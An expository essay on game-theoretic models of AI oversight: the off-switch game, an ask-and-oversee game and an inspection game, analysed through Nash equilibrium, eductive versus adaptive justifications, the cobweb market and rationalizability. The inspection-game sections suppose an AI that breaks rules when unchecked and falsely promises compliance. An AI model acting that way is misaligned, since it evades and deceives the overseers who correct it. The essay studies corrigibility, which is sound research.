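# Reasoning or learning: what could justify predicting that an AI and its overseers will play a corrigible equilibrium

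## Oversight as a game, and what an equilibrium prediction claims

Game-theoretic models of AI oversight treat an AI system and its overseer as players in a game. The overseer is a human, or a group of humans, who can approve, correct or shut down the AI system. Each player's result depends on the other's choices as well as its own, and the modeller works out which combinations of choices are stable. Several of these models include a stable combination in which the AI accepts correction and the overseer corrects it when correction is due. This result predicts how a real AI system and its overseers will behave only if there is some reason to expect them to arrive at that combination. Game theory has two classical candidates for that reason. The players may deduce the combination from what they know about the game and each other, or they may settle on it by adapting to experience.

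### Basic terms

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does at every point where they might have to choose, including points that never come up in practice. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the player's own standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with a standard example, the stag hunt. Two hunters lose track of each other, and each must decide alone whether to keep hunting a deer, which takes both of them to catch, or go for a hare, which takes one. The shared deer is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets 0.

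A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the other player. Each hunter's best response is to hunt what the other hunts, which yields 2 instead of 1 when the other goes for the deer and 1 instead of 0 when the other goes for a hare. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does, so a player can discard it without forming a view about the opponent. Neither hunter has a strictly dominated strategy.

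A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. It is strict if any such change would leave that player worse off. The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one in which both hunters pursue the deer and one in which both pursue hares. Players can also use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to the "pure" strategies they choose among. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. A player who randomises in equilibrium must do equally well with each strategy in the mixture, since otherwise they would drop the worse one. A mixed equilibrium is therefore never strict.

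Such games can be drawn as influence diagrams with several decision-makers. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses rectangles for decisions, diamonds for payoffs and circles for chance events. Arrows show what depends on what, and what a player knows when choosing. The three games below are small enough to present in tables.

### Corrigibility

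*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) briefly defines corrigibility as "an agent's amenability to correction, modification, or shutdown by authorised humans". This definition allows an agent to refuse some instructions. A corrigible agent defers to people with a legitimate claim to direct it, whereas a merely submissive agent follows any instruction, even a malicious one.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues framed the problem more broadly, asking for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system changes. Later statements are narrower. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals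 competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out both versions, then defines the requirement for specified circumstances because he thinks different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

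The games below model only one of Soares's four requirements, the tolerance of correction, and leave out deception and broken safeguards. They also model the overseer's conduct, which all these definitions omit. An AI that submits every plan to a supervisor who approves everything unread is corrigible, but this makes nobody safer. In a corrigible equilibrium, therefore, the AI submits to correction where it matters, and the overseer uses the power to correct when it is needed. The qualification "where it matters" is necessary because an AI that asked permission for every keystroke would be of little use.

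### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an act whose value to a human it does not know. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the human's benefit, so the two players have the same payoff.

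Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human can tell which it is but the AI cannot. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a faultless human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the act when it is bad. The human has four possible strategies, because they can allow or stop the act in the good case and allow or stop it in the bad case.

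| | Human permits only good acts | Human permits everything | Human stops everything | Human permits only bad acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI defers** | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| **AI acts** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **AI switches itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off is strictly dominated, since acting yields 2 more whatever the human's plan. The game's corrigible equilibrium, in which the AI defers and the human permits only good acts, is strict because the AI would fall from 6 to 2 by acting, and the human would fall to 2 or lower by adopting any other plan. The AI's margin of 4 matches the general formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who show that the incentive to defer to a rational human is the smaller of the expected value of the good acts (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss from the bad ones (0.4 × 10 = 4). This incentive is positive whenever the AI assigns some probability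 to both cases.

The table has other equilibria, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set aside by assuming a rational human. If the AI acts at once, the human's plan is never used, so every plan earns 2 and the human gains nothing by changing it. An AI facing a human who would stop everything gets 2 by acting and 0 by deferring, so "AI acts, human would stop everything" is an equilibrium. Acting is also an equilibrium alongside a human who would permit everything, or only bad acts. None of these equilibria is strict, and in each the human has a plan that they would have reason to abandon as soon as the AI deferred. Nash equilibrium allows them because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the concept "is insensitive to what happens off the path of play".

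If the human misjudges the act with probability *e*, in either direction, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the human instead grants permission at random with probability *p*, regardless of the act's value, deferring is worth 2*p*, which is never more than the 2 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and find the same tension between the AI's uncertainty and the human's fallibility. Their example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. If the AI is certain of the act's value, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)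 reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the human communicates a preference and the AI estimates the human's utilities from it. The AI never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is bounded, the AI leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

These results derive the AI's best response to a human whose behaviour the modeller has already fixed, so they assume the overseer's half of the corrigible equilibrium.

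### The ask-and-oversee game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) has both the AI and the human make a choice at each step of a longer task. The AI either plays, meaning it goes ahead, or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts or oversees. Correction happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees, and it may replace the AI's proposed action or shut the system down. Overman and Bayati deliberately don't let the human override an AI that plays, because they want to model settings where forced intervention is too costly or infeasible and safety depends on the AI voluntarily submitting to oversight.

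In one version of Overman and Bayati's model, the players share a reward that consists only of penalties for an unsafe action, for asking and for overseeing. The ask-and-oversee game reduces that version to a single situation, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Overman and Bayati. The expected harm from the AI's proposed action is 0.5, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. The harm is prevented only if the AI asks and the overseer oversees. Each cell gives the payoff that both players receive.

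| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| **AI asks** | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Ask and oversee is a strict equilibrium, and it is corrigible. If the AI alone switches to playing, it saves the 0.1 lost by asking but brings back the harm of 0.5, so the shared payoff drops from −0.2 to −0.6. The payoff drops by the same amount if the human alone switches to trusting. Play and trust is also a strict equilibrium, but one in which nobody corrects anything. If the AI alone starts asking, the trusting human lets the action proceed, so the harm remains and asking lowers the payoff from −0.5 to −0.6. If the human alone starts overseeing, there is no request to act on, and the payoff again drops to −0.6.

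The players have no conflict of interest here, and both prefer ask and oversee, by 0.3. But each player's part is worthwhile only if the other does theirs, as with the two hunters and the deer. The AI does better by asking if the chance that the human oversees is above 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. Likewise, the human does better by overseeing if the AI asks more than 20% of the time. There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which the AI asks and the human oversees exactly 20% of the time. It is worth −0.52 to each player, slightly worse than if the AI never asks and the human never oversees.

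Higher stakes do not remove the bad equilibrium. If the expected harm is 50 instead of 0.5, asking is worthwhile once the AI puts the chance of oversight above 0.2%, rather than 20%. But play and trust is still a strict equilibrium, because a player who makes the effort alone still prevents nothing and loses 0.1. Overman and Bayati prove that their many-step game has a safe equilibrium when the rewards are shared and some safe way of playing is available. The one-step game also has a safe equilibrium, but it has an unsafe one too.

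### The inspection game

An AI and its overseer may also want different things. The standard model of this is the inspection game, which researchers use for police and offenders and which also applies to an AI that might gain from breaking a rule. The AI chooses whether to comply or deviate, and the human chooses whether to check. The AI gets 0 if it complies, +1 if it deviates unchecked, and −4 if it deviates and the human checks. Checking lowers the human's payoff by 1, and an unchecked deviation lowers it by 5. Each cell gives the AI's payoff and then the human's.

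| | Human checks | Human does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **AI deviates** | −4, −1 | +1, −5 |

No cell is stable. If the AI complies, the human does better not to check; if the human does not check, the AI does better to deviate; if the AI deviates, the human does better to check; and if the human checks, the AI does better to comply. The only equilibrium is mixed, and each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent between its two options. Let *c* be the probability of a check. Deviating gives the AI an expected payoff of (1 − *c*) − 4*c* = 1 − 5*c*, which equals the 0 from compliance when *c* is 20%. Let *d* be the probability of a deviation. Checking gives the human a payoff of −1 whatever the AI does, and not checking gives −5*d* on average. The two are equal when *d* is also 20%.

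Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) give the general solution in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. With a gain *g* from an offence, a penalty *p*, an inspection cost *k* and a reward *r* for a successful catch, offences occur at the rate *k*/*r* and inspections at the rate *g*/*p*. (Their inspector earns a reward of 5, whereas the human above avoids a loss of 5, but this doesn't change the comparison between checking and not checking.) Each player's equilibrium rate depends only on the other player's payoffs, so a heavier penalty doesn't make the AI deviate less often. Doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 only lowers the rate of checking to 10%. Halving the inspection cost would halve the rate of deviation.

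The inspection game has no corrigible equilibrium. In equilibrium, the AI breaks the rule on a fifth of occasions and the human checks on a fifth. These choices are independent, so the AI breaks the rule unchecked on 16% of occasions. Some overseers might accept that rate, but this behavior is still far from that of an AI that submits where it matters and a human who intervenes when needed.

### From an equilibrium to a prediction

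Arguments that go from a model of this kind to a conclusion about safety share a common form.

1. The game has an equilibrium with a safety property, for example that the AI defers and the human corrects it.
2. The players will play that equilibrium.
3. So the safety property will hold.

The existence claim is mathematical, and anyone can check it from the payoffs, as above. That the payoffs misdescribe a real AI system can be a serious objection, but even when they are right, the inference can fail because it assumes that the players will play the equilibrium. This is a claim about behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The definition requires only that no player would gain by deviating if the others did their part, and it gives no reason to expect that they will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumption that players will play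 one specific equilibrium "relies on there being some mechanism or process" that brings them all to expect the same one.

The ask-and-oversee game illustrates the gap. Suppose the overseers have spent years with software that almost never asked for guidance, so they expect the new system to ask one time in ten. Their best response is to trust it. Suppose also that the AI expects to be trusted, so it plays instead of asking. Both sides respond optimally to their expectations, experience confirms those expectations, and the harm goes uncorrected. A proof that ask and oversee is an equilibrium would still be sound, but a prediction based on it would be wrong.

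The inspection game has only one equilibrium, so the players can't be confused about which one to play. But neither has a positive incentive to choose its equilibrium rate when the other does. When the human checks 20% of the time, the AI earns 0 whether it complies or deviates, so its payoffs give it no reason to deviate 20% of the time rather than 5% or 60%. The human is likewise indifferent between checking and not checking when the AI deviates 20% of the time.

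Published work on corrigibility often stops at the existence claim, and Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) say openly that theirs does. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* generalises the off-switch game to two AI agents under one human. Each agent can take either of two actions itself or let the human choose between them. They call a game corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium and both agents hand over the choice in it. This standard is stricter than the mere existence of a corrigible equilibrium, and it excludes cases like the ask-and-oversee game. They assume that the human plays a fixed strategy, because a person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world and will simply pick the best option on offer. They then compute the equilibrium for each combination of the agents' uncertainty about which game they are in and the probability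 that the human decides rationally, and map the region in which both agents seek supervision. Surprisingly, when the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, over some ranges an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

The map cannot show whether agents would ever reach the equilibria on it. Dable-Heath and colleagues leave this to further work. They ask whether agents trained with ordinary learning methods would learn the Nash equilibrium, and whether, without proper constraints, the agents might "'learn their way' out of the corrigibility region". Their appendix offers an untested hypothesis that agents that update their beliefs on the human's feedback would come to know what the human prefers, and would eventually stop asking if the human was less than perfectly rational.

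## Two classical reasons to expect equilibrium: reasoning and adaptation

John Nash's 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis gives two different explanations of why players might end up at an equilibrium. They appear on pages 21 and 23, and Nash published neither of them anywhere else (*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a Nobel seminar; Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

### Nash's two interpretations

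Nash called one explanation the "mass action" interpretation. Each position in the game has its own large population, and one member of each is drawn at random to play each round. These participants need not know the whole game or be capable of complex reasoning. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies", as Nash puts it in a passage that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes. Once the share of each population using each strategy stops changing, those shares form an equilibrium.

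In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1998) describes traders who meet in pairs to divide a gain of 4. Two cautious traders get 2 each. A bold trader who meets a cautious one gets 3 and leaves 1, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. Among cautious traders, a bold newcomer earns 3 instead of 2, so others copy the newcomer. Among bold traders, a cautious newcomer earns 1 instead of 0, so caution spreads. The shares stop changing when half the traders are bold, because both kinds then earn 1.5 on average. This is a mixed equilibrium, although no individual trader randomises.

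The mixed equilibrium of the inspection game can be read in a similar way. A deviation rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the AI systems in use always deviate while the rest always comply. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen ask in *Philosophy of Game Theory* why a player would bother to randomise between equally good options. This reading removes that puzzle, because no single system has to randomise. It doesn't show that the share of deviating systems would settle at 20%, which depends on how the AI systems and their overseers adjust to each other.

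Nash's other explanation starts from the question of what a "rational" prediction of rational people's play would be. Mailath sets out such an argument. Suppose a theory predicts exactly one strategy for each player, and the players are rational and know the theory. If one of them could gain by departing from the prediction, that player would, and the prediction would fail. So a theory that stays true when the players know it must predict a Nash equilibrium. Mailath objects that the argument assumes a theory with a unique prediction exists, which is the point at issue. In the ask-and-oversee game, the predictions "ask and oversee" and "play and trust" would both stay true if the players knew them, so the argument selects neither.

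Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, connects the two explanations to what players know. In 1838 the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two owners of mineral springs who choose how much water to sell. His account of how they reach equilibrium was disputed for decades because the owners seemed to ignore information they had. Streb argues that Nash resolved the problem by separating two cases. Players who know the game's structure can work out the equilibrium and expect it, while those who do not can adjust their choices based on the results. For example, Cournot's monopolist cannot observe the demand curve but can still find the price that brings in the most revenue.

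### Binmore's machine players

Game theorists usually credit the economist Ken Binmore with naming the justification based on reasoning "eductive" and the one based on learning "evolutive". In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) was responding to a field that had, by his count, at least ten rival equilibrium concepts with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part, Binmore (1988) explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines.

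Binmore gives his reasons in a later exchange with the economist Eddie Dekel. The usual "Bayesian" model describes a rational player by payoffs and by probabilities over every possible state of the world, including what each player does. Binmore objected that this leaves no room for a player to make a conscious choice. He wanted theorists to model how players think and how they arrive at equilibrium. A machine reaches its choice by definite steps, so a modeller can work out what it would do if it were slightly different. In *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, Dekel answers that the Bayesian model can allow for choice if each player assigns probabilities to everything except their own action. He concedes that the players then have no obvious common starting point for their probabilities.

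### What the players need

The eductive justification, in which players reason their way to an equilibrium, assumes in its full form that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. A player is rational if they choose a best response to what they believe. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The players must also be able to work out the consequences of what they know, reproducing each other's reasoning through as many layers as the game requires.

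In principle, the players can complete this process by thought alone before the first move, so it could apply to a shutdown decision that arises only once. If they stop early, the theory predicts only that they will play strategies they have not yet ruled out.

Even unlimited reasoning may leave players with a range of possible strategies. Common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose rationalizable strategies, which are the strategies that such knowledge does not rule out. It does not imply Nash equilibrium, though Dekel remarks that this was little known before 1984. Reaching equilibrium takes a further assumption about beliefs. Brandenburger and Aumann show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) that it is enough for two players to know each other's payoffs, rationality and conjectures, which are the probabilities each assigns to what the other will do.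 Mailath doubts that this is much of an advance, since assuming that players know each other's conjectures is hardly weaker than assuming equilibrium.

Adaptation requires less knowledge than reasoning does, but more time. A player who copies whatever has worked needs to know what succeeded, but not why, and doesn't need to know the other side's payoffs. But the players must face the same game repeatedly, or games similar enough for past experience to be a guide. The process may take many rounds and may never settle.

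An adaptive model also predicts behaviour before the end point, because it specifies how each period's behaviour follows from the last. If the game has several equilibria, the model can show which one a given starting point leads to. Mailath argues that the end point should be a Nash equilibrium. If behaviour settled on anything else, some player would have a better strategy available and, since the world had stopped changing, should eventually discover it. He adds, however, that a player who never tries a strategy, or never thinks of it, may never learn that it is better.

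The learners in these models are naive. They ignore how their own behaviour affects what others do later, and they do not consider that the others are adjusting too. Mailath thinks this is reasonable in a large population but not in a small one, where people would notice their own influence. An overseer who supervises a single AI system is in the small-population case. Relaxing the checks this month may change what the system does next month, and an overseer who understands this would take it into account when deciding how much to check.

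### Distinctions that are easily confused with this one

Nash presented his reasoning-based account of equilibrium as a prediction. The eductive justification can look like advice on how to play instead, because it concerns rational players, leaving adaptation to explain what people actually do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly follows this division, putting the knowledge that equilibrium requires under "theory of rationality" and the evolutive interpretation under "predictive theory". But anyone who claims that an AI system and its overseer will deduce an equilibrium is making a factual claim, which is false if either of them reasons differently.

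The difference between reasoning and adaptation is also separate from the difference between one-shot and repeated games. Players can treat a long series of encounters as one large game and reason about all of it before it begins. Conversely, two of Mailath's traders may meet only once, because the population accumulates the experience. Some models combine reasoning with experience. The discussion beneath *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* cites a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about rational players who are uncertain about each other and update their beliefs during a repeated game. Their play approaches Nash equilibrium in the limit if their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can happen.

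Either justification can apply to humans or machines. People can reach an equilibrium by imitation, and Binmore's rational players were machines. Machines also appear in evolutionary models. Dekel discusses two papers from 1990, one by Binmore and Larry Samuelson and the other by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, that apply an evolutionary stability test to simple automata playing a repeated game. Knowing that a player is an AI system is therefore not enough to determine which justification applies to it. A language model might work out its overseer's likely response when it chooses, or it might ask out of a habit acquired in training, without any such calculation.

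### Eductive stability and the cobweb market

The economist Roger Guesnerie turned the eductive justification into a test for equilibria. An equilibrium is eductively stable if it is the only outcome consistent with common knowledge of the model and of everyone's rationality. Desgranges (2014), in *Coordination of Expectations*, calls this a strong criterion because it assumes no prior knowledge of what others expect.

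The rational expectations hypothesis in economics assumes that people's forecasts are correct on average. Guesnerie argues that this does not follow from individual rationality, because correct forecasts are reasonable only if other people make them too. In *Understanding expectational coordination as a major intellectual challenge* (2020), he finds the same worry in a letter from the mathematician Henri Poincaré to the economist Léon Walras. Poincaré was willing to treat people as infinitely selfish, as a first approximation, but was more doubtful about treating them as infinitely clairvoyant.

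His standard example is a farm market, often called the cobweb market. Many small farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price at which they will sell. If they expect a high price they plant more, and the large harvest then pushes the price down. With demand *A* − *Bp* at price *p*, and supply *C* times the expected price, the market price is

price = *A*/*B* − (*C*/*B*) × expected price.

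The slope, *a* = −*C*/*B*, measures how strongly the actual price responds to the expected one. In equilibrium, the farmers expect the price that then occurs.

Take *A* = 12, *B* = 2 and *C* = 1, so that *a* = −0.5 and the price is 6 minus half the expected price. The equilibrium price is 4, since 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The farmers can find it by reasoning:

1. Nobody will buy at a price above 6, so the price cannot exceed 6.
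2. Every farmer knows this, so none will plant for a price above 6, and the price cannot fall below 6 − 3 = 3.
3. Every farmer knows that too, so none will plant for a price below 3, and the price cannot exceed 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.
4. By the same reasoning the price cannot fall below 3.75, and then it cannot exceed 4.125.

Each step halves the distance between the newest bound and 4, so in the end only 4 remains. Farmers who stopped after the fourth step would still know the price will lie between 3.75 and 4.125.

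Now take *A* = 20, *B* = 2 and *C* = 3. The slope is −1.5, the price is 10 minus 1.5 times the expected price, and the equilibrium is again 4. The farmers can rule out prices above 10, at which nobody buys. But if they all planted for a price of 10, the harvest would exceed what people would take even at a price of zero, so the farmers can't rule out any price between 0 and 10, and the reasoning stops after one step. Even if everyone believed from the start that the price would be between 3.9 and 4.1, the reasoning would fail, because a shared forecast of 4.1 leads to a price of 3.85, outside that range. In general, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the size of the slope, so the reasoning converges only if the slope *a* lies between −1 and 1.

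Farmers who learn from experience reach equilibrium under a different condition. In Guesnerie's version, each farmer moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way toward the latest price. Substituting the price equation into this rule shows that each season multiplies the gap between forecast and equilibrium by 1 − *w*(1 − *a*). At *a* = −0.5 this factor is 1 − 1.5*w*, which lies between −1 and 1 for every positive *w* up to 1, so learning always converges. At *a* = −1.5 it is 1 − 2.5*w*, and learning converges only if *w* is below 0.8. This agrees with Guesnerie's general result that every *w* between 0 and 1 works while *C* is smaller than *B*, and that the range of *w* that works shrinks toward zero as *C*/*B* rises above 1.

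The table follows the market with slope −1.5 from an initial forecast of 6.

| Season | Forecast (*w* = 0.2) | Price (*w* = 0.2) | Forecast (*w* = 1) | Price (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.13 | 3.81 | 10 | 0 |

The cautious learners, who give each new price a weight of 0.2, approach an equilibrium that common knowledge could not single out. Farmers who expect last season's price to return (a weight of 1) end up swinging permanently between 0 and 10. Farmers who forecast the average of all past prices would also approach the equilibrium, because the weight they give each new price falls to a half after the second season and keeps falling.

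Learning can also fail where reasoning fails. If the slope were +1.5, so that expecting a high price made the price higher, the factor would be 1 + 0.5*w*, which is above 1 for every positive weight, so any initial gap would grow. Expectations reinforce one another in this way in the ask-and-oversee game, where an AI that expects more oversight has more reason to ask, and a human who expects more requests has more reason to oversee.

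Long horizons make the eductive test harder to pass. Guesnerie reports joint work with George Evans and Bruce McGough on an economy of households that live forever and decide each period how much to save. Suppose everyone expects slightly more capital than the equilibrium amount for a long time, and therefore lower interest rates. They will consume more now and save less, and if the expectation lasts long enough, their planned capital falls far below the range everyone expected. The equilibrium therefore fails the test no matter how narrow the range of initial beliefs is. Adaptive learning eventually converges in this model if households revise their forecasts slowly enough, though they may stray far from equilibrium on the way.

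### The dispute over which justification to rely on

Mailath thinks that learning is the least problematic justification, and that an equilibrium is best understood as the resting state of a community "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior". He also considers other justifications, including agreement before play. Following Robert Aumann, he says that an agreement helps only if each side learns something from it about what the other will do. In the inspection game, an AI that plans to deviate does best if the human does not check, so it would promise to comply, just as an AI that plans to comply would, and the human would learn nothing from the promise. Talk is more likely to help in the ask-and-oversee game. An AI that plans to go ahead without asking gets −0.5 if the human trusts it and −0.6 if the human oversees, so it has no reason to say falsely that it will ask.

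Players may also coordinate on whatever way of playing seems obvious, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Mailath notes that learning partly works like this, because a shared history can make one pattern of play obvious to everyone. But he claims only that learning eventually leads players to Nash equilibrium in a range of settings, not in all of them.

Dekel agrees with Binmore that theorists need to study how players reach equilibrium, but he rejects the idea that models of machines or of adaptation should replace the Bayesian approach. Binmore imagined a collection of models, each suited to some environments. Dekel thinks many such collections are needed, including some based on reasoning, communication and psychology. He also doubts that studying adaptation would end disputes over which assumptions are plausible. Theorists would argue about reasonable dynamics instead of reasonable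 beliefs, and the results can depend on details such as whether time is discrete or continuous. The cobweb market supports his doubt. At a slope of −1.5, a weight of 0.7 leads to equilibrium and a weight of 0.9 does not, and nothing in the description of the market indicates which weight farmers will use.

He grants that the Bayesian approach, which reasons from rationality alone, has made little progress on the problem of multiple equilibria and has made it worse by casting doubt on older arguments. But he also sees a gap in evolutionary models, which usually hold the players' preferences fixed over long periods in which those preferences might well change. This gap is especially relevant to AI systems, since developers use training to change what a system pursues as well as how it pursues it.

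*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* argues that adaptation better describes real behaviour, because most people and organisations do not meet the demands of the eductive account. In the discussion beneath it, a reader asks whether evidence about simple learners could persuade someone who regards equilibrium as a matter of ideal rationality. The reply is that it could not, because highly rational players might reach an equilibrium even where simple learners fail, and predicting what highly rational players would do requires modelling them directly. Simple learners can also reach an equilibrium that reasoning alone would not single out. The farmers with a weight of 0.2 reach a price of 4 in a market where perfect reasoners could exclude no price between 0 and 10.

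## What common knowledge of rationality implies for oversight

Players in a game can rule out strategies much as the farmers in the cobweb market ruled out prices. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, worked out which strategies players can rule out when they have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality. Bernheim notes that a player might have many reasons to choose an equilibrium strategy, but that rationality alone does not require it.

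### Ruling out strategies

In a two-player game, a strategy is a best response to some conjecture about the other player's strategy exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it. Reasoning from common knowledge of rationality proceeds in rounds.

1. Both players are rational, so neither uses a strictly dominated strategy.
2. Each player knows that the other is rational, and therefore gives the other's dominated strategies a probability of zero. In the smaller game that remains, further strategies may be strictly dominated, and rational players drop those too.
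3. Each player knows that the other has completed round 2, so the reasoning repeats until there is nothing left to drop.

The remaining strategies are the rationalizable ones, and common knowledge of rationality cannot exclude any of them. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) restates a 1987 theorem by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showing that, for every rationalizable strategy, the players can have consistent beliefs such that their rationality is common knowledge and one of them uses that strategy.

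In the ask-and-oversee game, all four cells of the table are compatible with common knowledge of rationality, because every strategy is a best response to something the other player might do. An AI that asks can justify its choice by expecting oversight, because it thinks the human expects a request, and so on without end. An AI that plays can justify its choice equally well. If the AI plays because it expects trust, and the human oversees because they expect a request, both get −0.6, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

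The same is true of the inspection game, although its players justify their choices differently. An AI might comply because it expects a check. It might expect a check because it thinks the human expects it to deviate, and the human might expect that because they think the AI expects no check. The AI might expect no check because it thinks the human expects it to comply. This chain passes through all four strategies and returns to its start, so common knowledge of rationality rules out none of them. Two rational players with common knowledge of their rationality can therefore end up with an unchecked deviation, in which the human loses 5.

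Common knowledge of rationality supports a stronger prediction in the off-switch game, but only with an added assumption. Round 1 eliminates the AI's option of switching itself off. The procedure then stops, because the human's four plans all earn the same if the AI acts, so none strictly dominates another. A human who is certain that the AI will act can rationally plan to stop everything, and an AI that expects such a plan can rationally act. Permitting only good acts weakly dominates the other plans, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. But a rationalizable strategy can be weakly dominated, as Asheim and Dufwenberg point out.

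The addition is to assume that the human will be rational on receiving a request, even if they did not expect one. (Theorists dispute this kind of assumption for longer games.) Two steps then solve the game:

1. Once the AI has deferred, the human's plan determines the result, so the human chooses the best plan and permits only good acts.
2. The AI foresees this. It compares 6 from deferring with 2 from acting, and defers.

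### Knowing what the other player expects

Brandenburger and Aumann looked for the least that players must know to be in equilibrium. They begin with an easy case. If both players are rational and each knows what the other will do, then each is choosing a best response to the other's actual choice, and they are in equilibrium. Their theorem for two players replaces knowledge of the other's choice with knowledge of the other's conjecture. It has three premises:

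1. Each player knows both players' payoffs.
2. Each player knows that the other is rational.
3. Each player knows the other's exact conjecture.

Here, knowing something means giving it a probability of 1. Under these premises, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the human gives a positive probability to the AI deviating. The human knows the AI's payoffs, its conjecture, and that it is rational, so deviating must be a best response to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action to which either player's conjecture gives a positive probability. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, as an equilibrium requires.

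Suppose in the inspection game the AI thinks a check is 10% likely and the human thinks a deviation is 30% likely. Deviating is then worth 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI, and complying is worth 0. A human who knew all this would be certain that the AI will deviate, which contradicts the human's 30% estimate. The premises are consistent only if both probabilities are 20%.

The theorem's premises do not guarantee that the players' actions form an equilibrium. When both conjectures are 20%, both players are indifferent between their options, so the AI may deviate and the human may fail to check even though every premise holds. Brandenburger and Aumann assume that each player chooses a definite action, and they treat a mixed strategy as the other player's uncertainty about that choice. The 20% is therefore the human's degree of belief that the AI will deviate, and the AI need not deviate a fifth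 of the time. In a strict equilibrium, actions do match beliefs, because each player has only one best response. For an AI that is certain of oversight in the ask-and-oversee game, that response is to ask.

Each of the three equilibria of the ask-and-oversee game gives a pair of conjectures that satisfies the theorem's premises, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the others.

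The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the players know each other's conjectures. Suppose the AI thinks oversight is 10% likely and the human thinks a request is 90% likely. The AI plays, the human oversees, and both get −0.6, even if the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge. Now suppose that before choosing, each learns what the other had expected. The AI infers that the human was going to oversee, so it asks. The human infers that the AI was going to play, so they trust. Both have switched actions, so they still fail to coordinate and get −0.6. The theorem assumes that the players already know each other's current conjectures, and it includes no process by which they could learn them. Mailath's doubts about the theorem stem from this gap.

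However, players can be in equilibrium while knowing little about what the other knows. Brandenburger and Aumann describe two players, Rowena and Colin, who are in an equilibrium where each earns 1, although each would earn 2 in another. Each knows what the other will do, but Rowena does not know that Colin knows her choice, and she thinks it 50% likely that he is irrational. An AI and its overseer could likewise keep choosing play and trust while each has serious doubts about how the other thinks.

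One can also try to reach equilibrium by assuming a common prior, meaning that the players began with the same probabilities and now differ only because they have different information. With common knowledge of rationality, a common prior leads to what Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on related signals. Halpern and Moses explain that a correlated equilibrium reduces to a Nash equilibrium if the prior treats the players' choices as independent.

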